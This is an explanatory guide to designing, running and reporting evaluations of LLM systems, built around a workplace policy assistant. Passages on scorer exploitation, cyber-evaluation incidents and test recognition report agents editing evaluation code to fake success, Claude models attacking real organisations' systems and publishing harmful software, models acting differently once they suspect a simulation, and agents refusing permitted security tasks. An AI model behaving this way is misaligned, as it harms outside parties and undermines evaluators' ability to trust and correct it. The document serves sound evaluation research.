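Checking many effects raises the chance of a false discovery, just as trying many prompts does. Three factors have seven possible effects: three separate effects, three interactions between pairs and one interaction among all three. If none of the seven is real, independent tests at the 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. If the drop to 74% is unexpected, the company can retest that combination with new questions before paying for higher effort.

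These decisions belong in the preregistration. The Network also asks evaluators to have the experiments and a draft of the report reviewed and approved before setting up the model for testing. For the policy assistant, the draft might contain the empty table of eight combinations, the number of questions in each, the scoring rules, and a statement that the company will use high effort if that setting gains at least five points. Writing the report first can expose a gap in the design, such as a conclusion that none of the planned measurements would support, while it is still easy to fix.

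Rabanser and colleagues similarly chose their metrics before running the experiments, so that their suspicion that progress was slow couldn't influence the choice. Their formula for outcome consistency still contained a mistake. Because they had published the formula, four readers independently noticed the error, and the team could correct it and explain the change in the final version.

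## Running the tests and reporting them

Once the design is approved, the company can run its tests. Suppose that six months later the policy assistant gives several employees wrong answers about parental leave, and a tester wants to know whether it made the same mistake in the original test. The tester can't tell from the score of 93%, and needs the original questions and replies, along with enough detail about the system to run it again in the same state.

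### What to record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, including those of any model judge, and to store the logs with details of the system and the test code. For the policy assistant, the record might contain the following.

| Record | Example | What a tester can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Model and provider | Exact version name, provider, dates of the run | Whether the provider has since replaced the model |
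| Settings | Temperature 0, high reasoning effort, filters on | Whether a rival's better score came from more reasoning |
| Context | Instructions, document versions, passages retrieved for each question | Whether a wrong answer started with the wrong passage |
| Code | Identifier of the exact saved version | Whether a change in scoring moved the result |
| Replies and verdicts | All 400 replies, with the grader's reasons | Which 28 answers were wrong |
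| Purpose | Trial, tuning or final run | Whether someone reported a tuning score by mistake |

The tester should save the text that the model received as well as the template that produced it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's input can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards because parts of it come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider.

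Even a perfect record won't let anyone reproduce every reply. At temperature zero, the model always picks the fragment of text with the highest score, but when two scores are nearly equal, rounding can change which fragment that is. The rest of the reply then continues from a different fragment. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. Providers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

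It makes more sense to expect a similar score than identical replies. Suppose the assistant always answers 352 of the 400 questions correctly, always gets 8 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. It will average 372, and two runs will usually differ by no more than nine. A second run scoring 369 would reproduce the first, while one scoring 350 would suggest that something had changed.

### Turning the protocol into code

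Evaluation software sends the questions, handles errors and saves the logs. Two widely used open-source examples are lm-eval, from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In lm-eval, a tester describes each task in a configuration file that names the dataset, the prompt template, the metric and a version number. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answers and a "scorer" that grades them, so the tester can replace the scorer without changing the rest. With either tool, another team can run the protocol itself instead of having to interpret a description of it.

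The Network recommends three-part version numbers. If the policy test starts as 1.0.0, correcting a bug makes it 1.0.1, adding questions about the union agreement makes it 1.1.0, and replacing the answer key with a rubric makes it 2.0.0.

Fixing a bug can still change the score a lot. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict answer ranges in CORE-Bench that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. If the company finds that its scorer has been rejecting "two working weeks", it can apply the corrected scorer to the saved replies from earlier versions of the assistant. The scores are then comparable again, and the company doesn't have to pay for new answers.

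### Small runs and transcript reading

A tester should begin with perhaps ten questions and read all the replies and logs. This is usually enough to find problems such as a length limit that cuts off replies or logs that omit the retrieved passages. The Network suggests alternating between small and larger runs until the setup works.

Rarer problems appear only in the full run, which may produce more text than anyone can read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for analysing these logs, which the UK AISI and the US CAISI worked on with other evaluators. Evaluators state the purpose, organise the logs, read a sample, narrow the question, build an automatic scanner, check it against human labels, and only then analyse the results. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI says its contribution grew out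 of finding and fixing cases of cheating in its own evaluations.

The worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. The team ran each challenge ten times, for 400 attempts, and the model scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the failures and found that the agent had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway, so the score partly measured the agent's willingness to do the tasks. They searched the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the search missed clear refusals because models refuse in many ways. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, this scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading the transcript.

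Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to look at successes that took suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. They also recommend checking transcripts that a scanner didn't flag. Suppose a scanner looks for invented rules in 4,000 of the policy assistant's replies and flags 60, of which a personnel officer confirms 48. If the officer also reads 200 of the other 3,940 and finds two with invented rules, the scanner probably missed about 39. That estimate is rough because it rests on two replies, but reporting 48 as the total would clearly be wrong.

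Reading logs can change a result substantially. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had understated leading agents' pass^5, the rate at which they succeed in all of five attempts, by nearly 50%.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, is hard to detect from total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 72 models from after June 2024 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer models scored markedly higher despite the harder questions. They may be better, or they may have been trained on some of the test material, and the total scores are consistent with both explanations.

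Test questions can also leak through the prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent in τ-bench's official code that came with sample conversations for the model to imitate, some of which were real test items. The researchers noticed this in the logs only after evaluating the agent, and they removed the agent from their analysis. Searching the prompt for test questions before the first run would have revealed the problem.

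Testers usually can't search a model's training data, so the main remedy for contamination there is to keep some questions private. Suppose an evaluator splits questions at random into a published set of 1,000 and a private set of 500, and a model later answers 90% of the published questions correctly but only 78% of the private ones. The margin of error on the 12-point gap is about four points, so the gap is probably due to contamination rather than chance, and the private score is more reliable.

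In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on secret data. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset with a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to test on it. The programme started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST (2026) intends to build up to hundreds of tests in four phases. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, so a company choosing a model to answer employees' questions about leave will learn little from AITE for now. But the company can easily run its own test on unpublished data, because its employees' questions aren't public.

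### A model served badly

A provider can run the right model incorrectly. Suppose its servers accept less text than the company assumes, so the last four pages of the 40-page leave policy are cut from the model's input. If a tenth of questions depend on those pages, accuracy could fall from 93% to about 84%. The company would not see the error in the protocol, because the model's name and settings would all be as planned.

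The Network advises comparing early results with published scores, but the comparison may not reveal the damage, because an exploratory set may contain only two to five questions. A healthy assistant would answer all five questions correctly about 70% of the time, and the damaged one about 42% of the time. The company's own assistant also has no published score to compare against.

A better check is to rerun 200 of the tuning questions before each test and compare the answers with earlier ones. The damaged assistant would get about 167 right instead of 186, and the new errors would all concern the same pages. This check doesn't use any of the evaluation questions.

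### Models that exploit the scorer

An agent can get a high score without doing the task. In some of the cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents found answers online, copied solutions from later versions of the code they were supposed to repair, or altered the evaluation code so that it reported success.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a rough indication of how common exploitable scoring is. The company trains its models partly in environments that score their attempts automatically, much as a test does. When it reviewed these environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% for problems that included exploitable scoring, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The figure covers several kinds of fault in training environments, so it isn't an estimate for published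 benchmarks. Still, Anthropic had missed many of these faults despite having strong reasons to look for them.

Evaluators can keep answers and scoring code where the agent can't reach them, and scan the transcripts for shortcuts. They also have to decide whether the agent needs the internet. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST AI 800-2 treats this choice as particularly consequential.

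The policy assistant can't edit its scorer, but its developers could exploit it by accident. If the scorer accepts any reply that contains the right number, a prompt that makes the assistant list every possible entitlement will score highly. Reading five of the replies will reveal the problem.

### Checking the test environment

In many cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models' prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew about the open connection.

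In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The written protocol described a sealed environment, so anyone who checked only the protocol would have approved it.

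Anthropic now asks outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They must confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look for other routes. Prompts should use the wording "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas the statement would then be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

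Isolation isn't always possible. In a separate incident in 2026, UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122 runs. Live monitoring limited the damage in this case, whereas Anthropic found its own incidents weeks or months after they happened.

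An office assistant can cause similar but smaller accidents. If the tester connects the policy assistant's tool for filing leave requests to the live personnel system, the test could book real holidays. Before the run, the tester should file one request from a dummy account and confirm that it appears only in the test database.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result may not carry over to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

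A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence of what drives its behaviour. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should have avoided such strong claims.

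Changing the cues and watching what the model does is more dependable than reading its explanation. Testers should also remove accidental cues. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to agents, in which error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". The Network asks evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being in a test, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. For the policy assistant, a tester could send 200 questions exactly as employees wrote them and the same 200 under the heading "Evaluation item", then compare the answers.

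### What a report should contain

The notation in Cybenko and colleagues' TEL'M works as a short form for reporting each property. It has four entries: the distribution of inputs, the test data and their number, the procedure that turns the data into an estimate, and the confidence that another test set would give a similar estimate. For the policy assistant, the distribution would be employees' recent questions that the documents cover, the test data would be 400 of those questions, the procedure would be averaging the officers' verdicts and adjusting for topics, and the confidence would be 95%.

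A reader could fill in all four entries and still not know which version of the assistant the company tested. AI 800-2 puts more weight on sharing data and wording claims carefully. According to Princeton University, the draft asks evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider reporting item-level results as well as totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers recommend that evaluators also report the variation between runs and whether a person will check the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an aid but too low for full automation.

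*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends also sharing the evaluation's purpose and any conflicts of interest. If the assistant's supplier ran the test, the company's managers should know that.

Testers should qualify a claim such as "the assistant is 93% accurate." They could report that version 1.4, tested in November with that month's documents, gave a correct and supported answer to 372 of 400 questions sampled from 40 topics, with a 95% interval of 89% to 96%. They should add that the test didn't cover questions outside the documents, and that a new model or leave policy would require another test.

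### Releasing item-level results

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. With such data, outsiders can look for faulty questions, such as those that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones.

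Item-level results also make comparisons sharper, because they show which questions each model got right and totals don't. Suppose model A answers 830 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B 860. Their 95% Wilson intervals overlap, and ISED suggests that there may then be no statistical reason to prefer either model. But suppose the item-level results show that only B was right on 40 questions and only A on 10. A split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons of equally good models.

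The main objection is that published questions become training data. A developer can also use them to generate thousands of similar questions to train on. ISED therefore thinks that evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large share of the test, though how large is still under debate. Evaluators can also add canary strings to what they publish. These unusual sequences of characters help reveal whether a model has trained on the file, but they don't prevent it.

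ISED's other compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public might get a description of the dataset and a few invented examples, while government bodies and the developer see more. ISED would handle dangerous material, such as questions about weapons or methods for defeating a model's safeguards, the same way.

Evaluators could publish each item's score under a code number and withhold its text to protect future tests. Readers could then compare two models, but they could not tell whether a question was faulty. Giving an independent auditor access to the full set seems the most practical way to check the questions while keeping them secret.

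The company faces the same choice with its supplier. The supplier needs to see the 28 wrong answers to fix them, but if it receives all 400 questions, it can tune the assistant to them and the next score will mean little. The company can share only the 28 questions and their answers, with employees' personal details removed, and write new questions to replace the ones it shared.

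## Release decisions and retesting after changes

The policy assistant scored 93% in the tester's report, with an interval of 89% to 96%, but the company's managers still need to decide whether employees may use it. Software engineers base such decisions on acceptance tests, which check whether a system does what its customer requires. After each later change, they also run regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. A release gate is a rule, set in advance, that blocks a release unless the system reaches stated results.

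### Acceptance contracts as gates

*Acceptance Test-Driven Large Language Model Development* (Faragó, 2024) describes an adaptation of test-driven development's red-green cycle at Mediform, a company whose telephone assistant handles patients' calls to medical practices. The team searches anonymised calls for conversations that went wrong and turns them into test dialogues that the current system fails (red). It then adds similar dialogues to the training data, trains the model, and checks that the test dialogues now pass (green).

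Retraining a model or rewording its prompt may change its answers to any question, so rerunning the old tests matters as much as running new ones. Side effects are harder to predict than in ordinary software because training takes the place of writing code. A programmer who adds a rule for people hired on 29 February can usually see which other inputs it affects.

Liang's acceptance contracts translate fairly directly into gates. For the policy assistant, the company might choose these:

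| Contract | Test | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are correct and supported | New random sample of employees' questions | Lower 95% limit above 90%, allowing for shared topics |
| Every employee group gets good answers | 200 questions from each group | At least 90% correct in each |
| No reply reveals another employee's data | Access checks on the records tool; 3,000 hostile requests | No failures |
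| The assistant asks for missing details and refers uncovered questions to the personnel department | 200 such questions | At least 95% handled properly |
| Earlier abilities still work | 200 regression tests | At most five failures, none of them critical |
| Replies are prompt | Response times in all these tests | 95% within five seconds |
| The personnel department has less work | Limited release | Fewer calls and no rise in complaints |

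Separate gates stop a good result on one contract from making up for a bad one on another. If the company averaged all the results into a single score, high accuracy could offset a privacy leak.

The frameworks mostly leave the thresholds to their users. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) requires formal acceptance of the evidence for US Defense Department systems but doesn't prescribe an acceptable level of performance or risk. One sensible starting point is how well the current process performs. If personnel officers answer 92% of emailed questions correctly, an assistant that gets 90% right and replies at once may be good enough. If the officers get 99% right, giving the assistant all 5,000 monthly questions would add about 450 wrong answers a month.

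Eventually a version will narrowly miss a gate just before a deadline. Liang would have the company record any waiver, including who approved it and what risk remains, and justify any change to a threshold. Otherwise a manager can lower the threshold from 90% to 88% after seeing the results so that the version passes.

### When every test must pass

Requiring every regression test to pass works less well as the suite grows. If the assistant has an independent 99% chance of passing each of 200 tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

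Such an assistant fails two tests on average. If the gate allows up to five failures, the assistant passes the gate 98% of the time. If a bad change lowers its chance of passing each test to 95%, the assistant passes the gate only 6% of the time. A limit of two failures would catch more bad changes but would also block the healthy assistant about a third of the time.

A system can stay within the limit on total failures and still have a fault, for instance if all five failures concern jury duty. To check for this, the tester can rerun each failed test ten times. A test with a 99% pass rate will fail two or more of the ten reruns only 0.4% of the time, so two failures are good evidence that something has broken. Rerunning a test until it passes, as programmers sometimes do with unreliable tests, would often hide the fault, because even a test whose pass rate has dropped to 50% will pass at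 least once in three reruns 88% of the time.

### When no failure is acceptable

The privacy gate allows no leaks at all. But as Liang points out, a suite without critical failures doesn't prove that the probability of failure is zero. If each of n independent tests has a probability p of revealing a leak, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence satisfies

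(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a leak, the leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the company needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 clean tests. If these rates applied to ordinary questions, 1% would mean 50 leaks a month and 0.1% would mean five.

The bound covers only requests like the ones in the test. The company may learn little more from three thousand rewordings of ten attacks than from the ten attacks themselves, and rewordings can't cover an attack that nobody has thought of. The gate therefore also includes ordinary software tests of the records tool.

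If a test reveals a leak and the company fixes it, the count of clean results restarts from zero, because the earlier results came from a different version.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the company tries a new version on the same 400 questions. The new version corrects 18 of the 28 wrong answers but gets 10 questions wrong that the old version got right. The score rises from 372 to 380, or from 93% to 95%.

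The exact McNemar test looks only at the 28 questions on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(28,18) + C(28,19) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.18,

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 28. The improvement could easily be luck. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, notes that pairing makes it more powerful than an unpaired test because both models face the same items.

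Eight corrections and no new errors would also have raised the score to 95%, but with a p-value of 0.008. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the two scores alone.

Whether the company should release the new version depends on what the gate asks. The 95% interval for the difference, assuming independent questions, is

(18 − 10)/400 ± 1.96 × √(28 − 8²/400)/400,

which is 2.0 ± 2.6 points, or −0.6 to 4.6. The version fails a gate that demands evidence of improvement. It passes one that demands only evidence that accuracy hasn't fallen by more than a point. The stricter rule makes sense if the new version costs twice as much to run, and the looser one if the provider is about to withdraw the old model. The company has to choose before it sees the results.

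Someone should also read the ten new errors. If they all come from warehouse workers, the overall gain is a poor reason to release. But some of the errors may be due to chance. If an assistant has a 50% chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, a second run with no changes will appear to fix about ten answers and break about ten others.

Repeated trials help separate real changes from this noise. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows the reliable change index from clinical psychology, which divides a change by its standard error and counts the change as reliable if the ratio is above 1.96. Suppose the assistant's success rate on one question falls from 90% to 70%. With a simple standard error, the ratio is 1.2 after ten trials of each version but 2.6 after fifty. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) uses fifty trials per item to study updates of commercial models. It also corrects for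 the number of items, since checking 400 unchanged questions at the 5% level would flag about 20.

New errors are common even when a model clearly improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates within families of small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, each one broke 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that the old version had solved. No single warning sign reliably predicted these losses, and the signs studied require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. A modest update isn't necessarily safer, since *MUSCLE* (2024) found more new errors when the overall gain was smaller.

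### Prompt changes that help one task and harm another

Changing a prompt can do as much damage as changing the model. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Daniel Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were extracting data as JSON, answering questions from supplied sources with citations, and following instructions such as those on length and layout. Each model attempted the 30 cases in each task once per prompt, at temperature zero. A case passed only if the answer met every automatic check.

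| Model and task | Baseline | Short wrapper | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

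General rules added to the user's prompt raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its score for cited answers from 26 to 9. Commey designed the guidance in the last column not to conflict with the tasks, but Qwen still gave fewer acceptable cited answers with it than with the baseline.

The drop from 26 to 9 is large enough to interpret, but some of the other differences are too small. The baseline failed only four cases, so the rules can have fixed at most four and broken at most 21, and even that split gives a p-value of about 0.001. Llama's drop from 19 to 16 is too small to interpret, because even three new failures with no corrections would give a p-value of 0.25. Many of the cases are variations on a template, so both calculations probably overstate the evidence somewhat.

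The experiment can't show how often this happens with current, much stronger models. Its baseline was deliberately simple, and its checks tested for citation markers and expected words, not whether a source supported the answer. But it shows why a tester shouldn't judge a prompt change only on the task it was meant to improve. If the company adds a rule that makes the policy assistant fill in leave forms more neatly, it should also check that the assistant still cites its sources.

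### Choosing what to retest

Running every test after every change is expensive, especially if personnel officers have to grade the answers. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes matching the testing effort to the risk. The framework draws on work with an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. It covers six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse.

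Zhou spreads the tests over the usual levels of software testing:

- **Unit tests** run on every code change and cover the parts around the model, such as filters, the search component and the code that assembles prompts.
- **Integration tests** run whole sets of questions on accuracy, policy, privacy and bias against a trial copy of the system. They decide whether a version can move towards release.
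- **System tests** use realistic scenarios and, where appropriate, small pilots before release.

Several of the tests would suit the policy assistant. To test privacy, the company could add invented employees to a test database and search the replies for their names. To test for bias, it could ask the same question on behalf of people who differ only in age or gender.

Zhou also recommends a frozen regression suite, which is a compact set of important cases and past failures. The company would run it whenever the model, the prompt, the ranking of search results or a large part of the documents changed. Answers may be worded differently from the previous version's, but they must still meet the same requirements. Australia's government guidance similarly warns in *Evaluate* that a step change in data or parameters can have larger consequences in an AI system than a small change in ordinary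 software.

Under Zhou's approach, a new model provider might trigger the full suite and another round of hostile testing, while a minor prompt change might need only part of the suite. Commey's results suggest caution, because adding a few general rules to the end of a prompt looks like a minor change. Even the reduced suite should therefore include some questions for every task. Zhou gives no thresholds and hasn't yet tested whether the framework reduces faults.

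### A release gate in use

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes four weeks of using a quality gate on a marketing assistant that was still in development. The gate measured task success, memory of earlier turns, response time, safety and the share of answers with evidence. A version that met all five targets went forward. Engineers had to investigate near misses, and a version with a result below 70% of any target was rejected.

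Of 38 test runs, the first two failed and the other 36 passed. In the two failed runs, only 50% of the relevant answers had evidence, against a target of 80%. Maiorano reports that ordinary software tests alone would have passed both. Because no later version failed, the study offers little evidence about how well the gate detects subtler faults.

Two people also judged 60 answers, 20 that had failed the automatic checks and 40 that had passed. Their agreement with the checks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.17 and 0.00, partly because 16 of the 20 failures were for slowness, which people can't detect by reading an answer. More worryingly, a model judge rejected nine of the 40 passing answers for problems such as invented product features and replies that broke off early.

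The safety threshold of a 95% pass rate would be far too lenient for the policy assistant's privacy contract, because a version that leaked data in response to one in twenty hostile requests would still pass.

A company can test a release gate by deliberately breaking the system. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes removing key safety instructions from a system that handles support tickets. The share of replies that complied with policy fell by 97 points on one dataset and 93 on another, and the gate blocked the release in both cases. It also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by two points on one dataset. With 60 tickets per dataset, two points is about one ticket, so a gate this strict might block harmless versions too.

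The choice of test questions matters at least as much as the pass thresholds. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studies automatic repairs to programs after a change in software they depend on. A gate that used typical inputs released 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. Similarly, if the company raises the number of leave days employees can carry over from five to eight, the system may pass two hundred old questions because none covers carryover. The first new test should therefore cover the changed rule.

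### Staged release and monitoring

The company doesn't have to give everyone the new version as soon as it passes the gates. In a shadow deployment, which Zhou suggests for high-risk uses, the new version answers real questions but users don't see its replies. The company can then compare both versions on all 5,000 monthly questions. If they disagree on 7%, the officers can start by reviewing those 350 pairs of answers, although this won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. A shadow deployment also won't show how employees would have responded to the new answers.

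In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate return to the old version if results worsen. For the policy assistant, 10% of traffic over two days is only about 33 questions. If accuracy had fallen from 93% to 84%, the company would expect about five wrong answers instead of two, too small a difference to be a clear warning. Collecting 400 answers at that rate would take 24 days. A two-day canary can catch an assistant that crashes or refuses everything, but a company that gets this few questions needs a longer one to detect a loss of accuracy.

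After full release, the company should keep monitoring complaints, refusals, response times and the mix of topics, and have officers grade a random sample of answers. Complaints alone can miss errors, because an employee who gets a plausible wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong. Zhou also recommends rerunning selected tests on the live system, which can reveal a change the provider hasn't announced. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a new risk.

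Each confirmed failure should become a permanent test. *ATDLLMD* (Faragó, 2024) builds this into the development cycle by using data from validating one version to extend the training and test sets for the next. In the case of the employee who falsely claimed ten extra days, the company should add her question, several variations of it, and a question from someone whose approval is on record. Without the last question, a version that rejects every claim of approval would pass.

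A suite built this way contains far more awkward questions than employees normally ask, so its pass rate is useful for comparing versions but isn't an estimate of the assistant's accuracy. Estimating accuracy still requires a random sample.

### Tuning to the suite

The longer a team works with the same tests, the less a pass means, because its changes may suit only those 200 questions.

The company could build the rotating hidden test sets that Liang requires by drawing new questions from each month's traffic. It could use each set for one release decision and then move it to the regression suite, where developers can study it freely.

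Rotating test questions makes scores harder to compare over time. In Maiorano's study, the success rate gradually fell as the suite grew from 59 to 133 tests. The new tests were probably harder, but the data can't rule out that the assistant got worse. The company can avoid this ambiguity by running the old and new versions of the assistant on the same fresh questions.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck, even when each version is tested on new questions. An assistant with a true accuracy of exactly 90% has about a 2.4% chance of scoring at least 372 out of 400. If the team submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 38%. The company can limit the number of attempts or, when a version passes after many failures, require it to pass again on another new sample.

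## Whether staged frameworks improve evaluations

Putting a policy assistant through every stage would take a company weeks, and its managers could reasonably ask what they gained. The case for staged frameworks rests on three claims that need different evidence: current evaluations have the faults that the frameworks name, repairing a fault changes the results, and adopting a whole framework leads to better decisions. There is good evidence for the first two claims but very little for the third.

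### How common the faults are

Cybenko and colleagues named no papers when they listed the faults of published evaluations, so evidence of those faults has to come from audits. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and model users. It divides a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement, but has no criteria for retirement because nobody can assess that stage while a benchmark is still in use.

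At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark. A criterion earned 15 points if the benchmark fully met it, 10 if it partly did, 5 if the developers only mentioned it and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and four more had one for only some of the results. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. TEL'M's list includes missing error bounds and unrepeatable work. Bean and colleagues found the same neglect of statistics when they reviewed construct validity in a much larger sample.

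McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, asked how likely a benchmark is to mislead someone who is deciding whether to use a model. They collected 57 ways this could happen, and 196 mitigations, from the documentation of 26 benchmarks. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and mitigations reduce either number. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such runs, which they estimate makes the failure 70% less likely. The risk (severity times likelihood) falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has no such restriction and gets no points for this failure.

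The 26 benchmarks' average scores ranged from 13 to 74, where 100 means that the developers have mitigated every known risk. They scored lowest on longevity, or how well a benchmark stays informative over time, with 24 scoring 28 or less. Sixteen defined their task too broadly to cover it properly, a mistake that TEL'M's first step should prevent.

These scores depend heavily on judgement. When five of the researchers separately assessed the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations. AILuminate came first overall, and at least one person worked on both AILuminate and BenchRisk.

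McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between their *BenchRisk* scores and those Reuel and colleagues gave in *BetterBench*. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored twice as high as the general-knowledge test MMLU in *BetterBench* (11.0 against 5.5) but only slightly higher in *BenchRisk* (43 against 40). One reason is that the audits can reward opposite choices, with *BetterBench* giving credit for publishing test data and *BenchRisk* for keeping it private. A company looking for a better benchmark therefore has to decide what it will use the benchmark for.

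Neither team drew a random sample of benchmarks or examined the private tests that companies run on their own systems. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best figures on those tests, which come from a study at Microsoft with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. Smaller companies may do worse, but the study covered only Microsoft.

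### What happens when testers repair a fault

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for faults that change models' scores. They set two conditions for benchmarks that test agents. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that the scorer records a success if and only if the agent has succeeded. They built a checklist from these conditions, added a part on reporting, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

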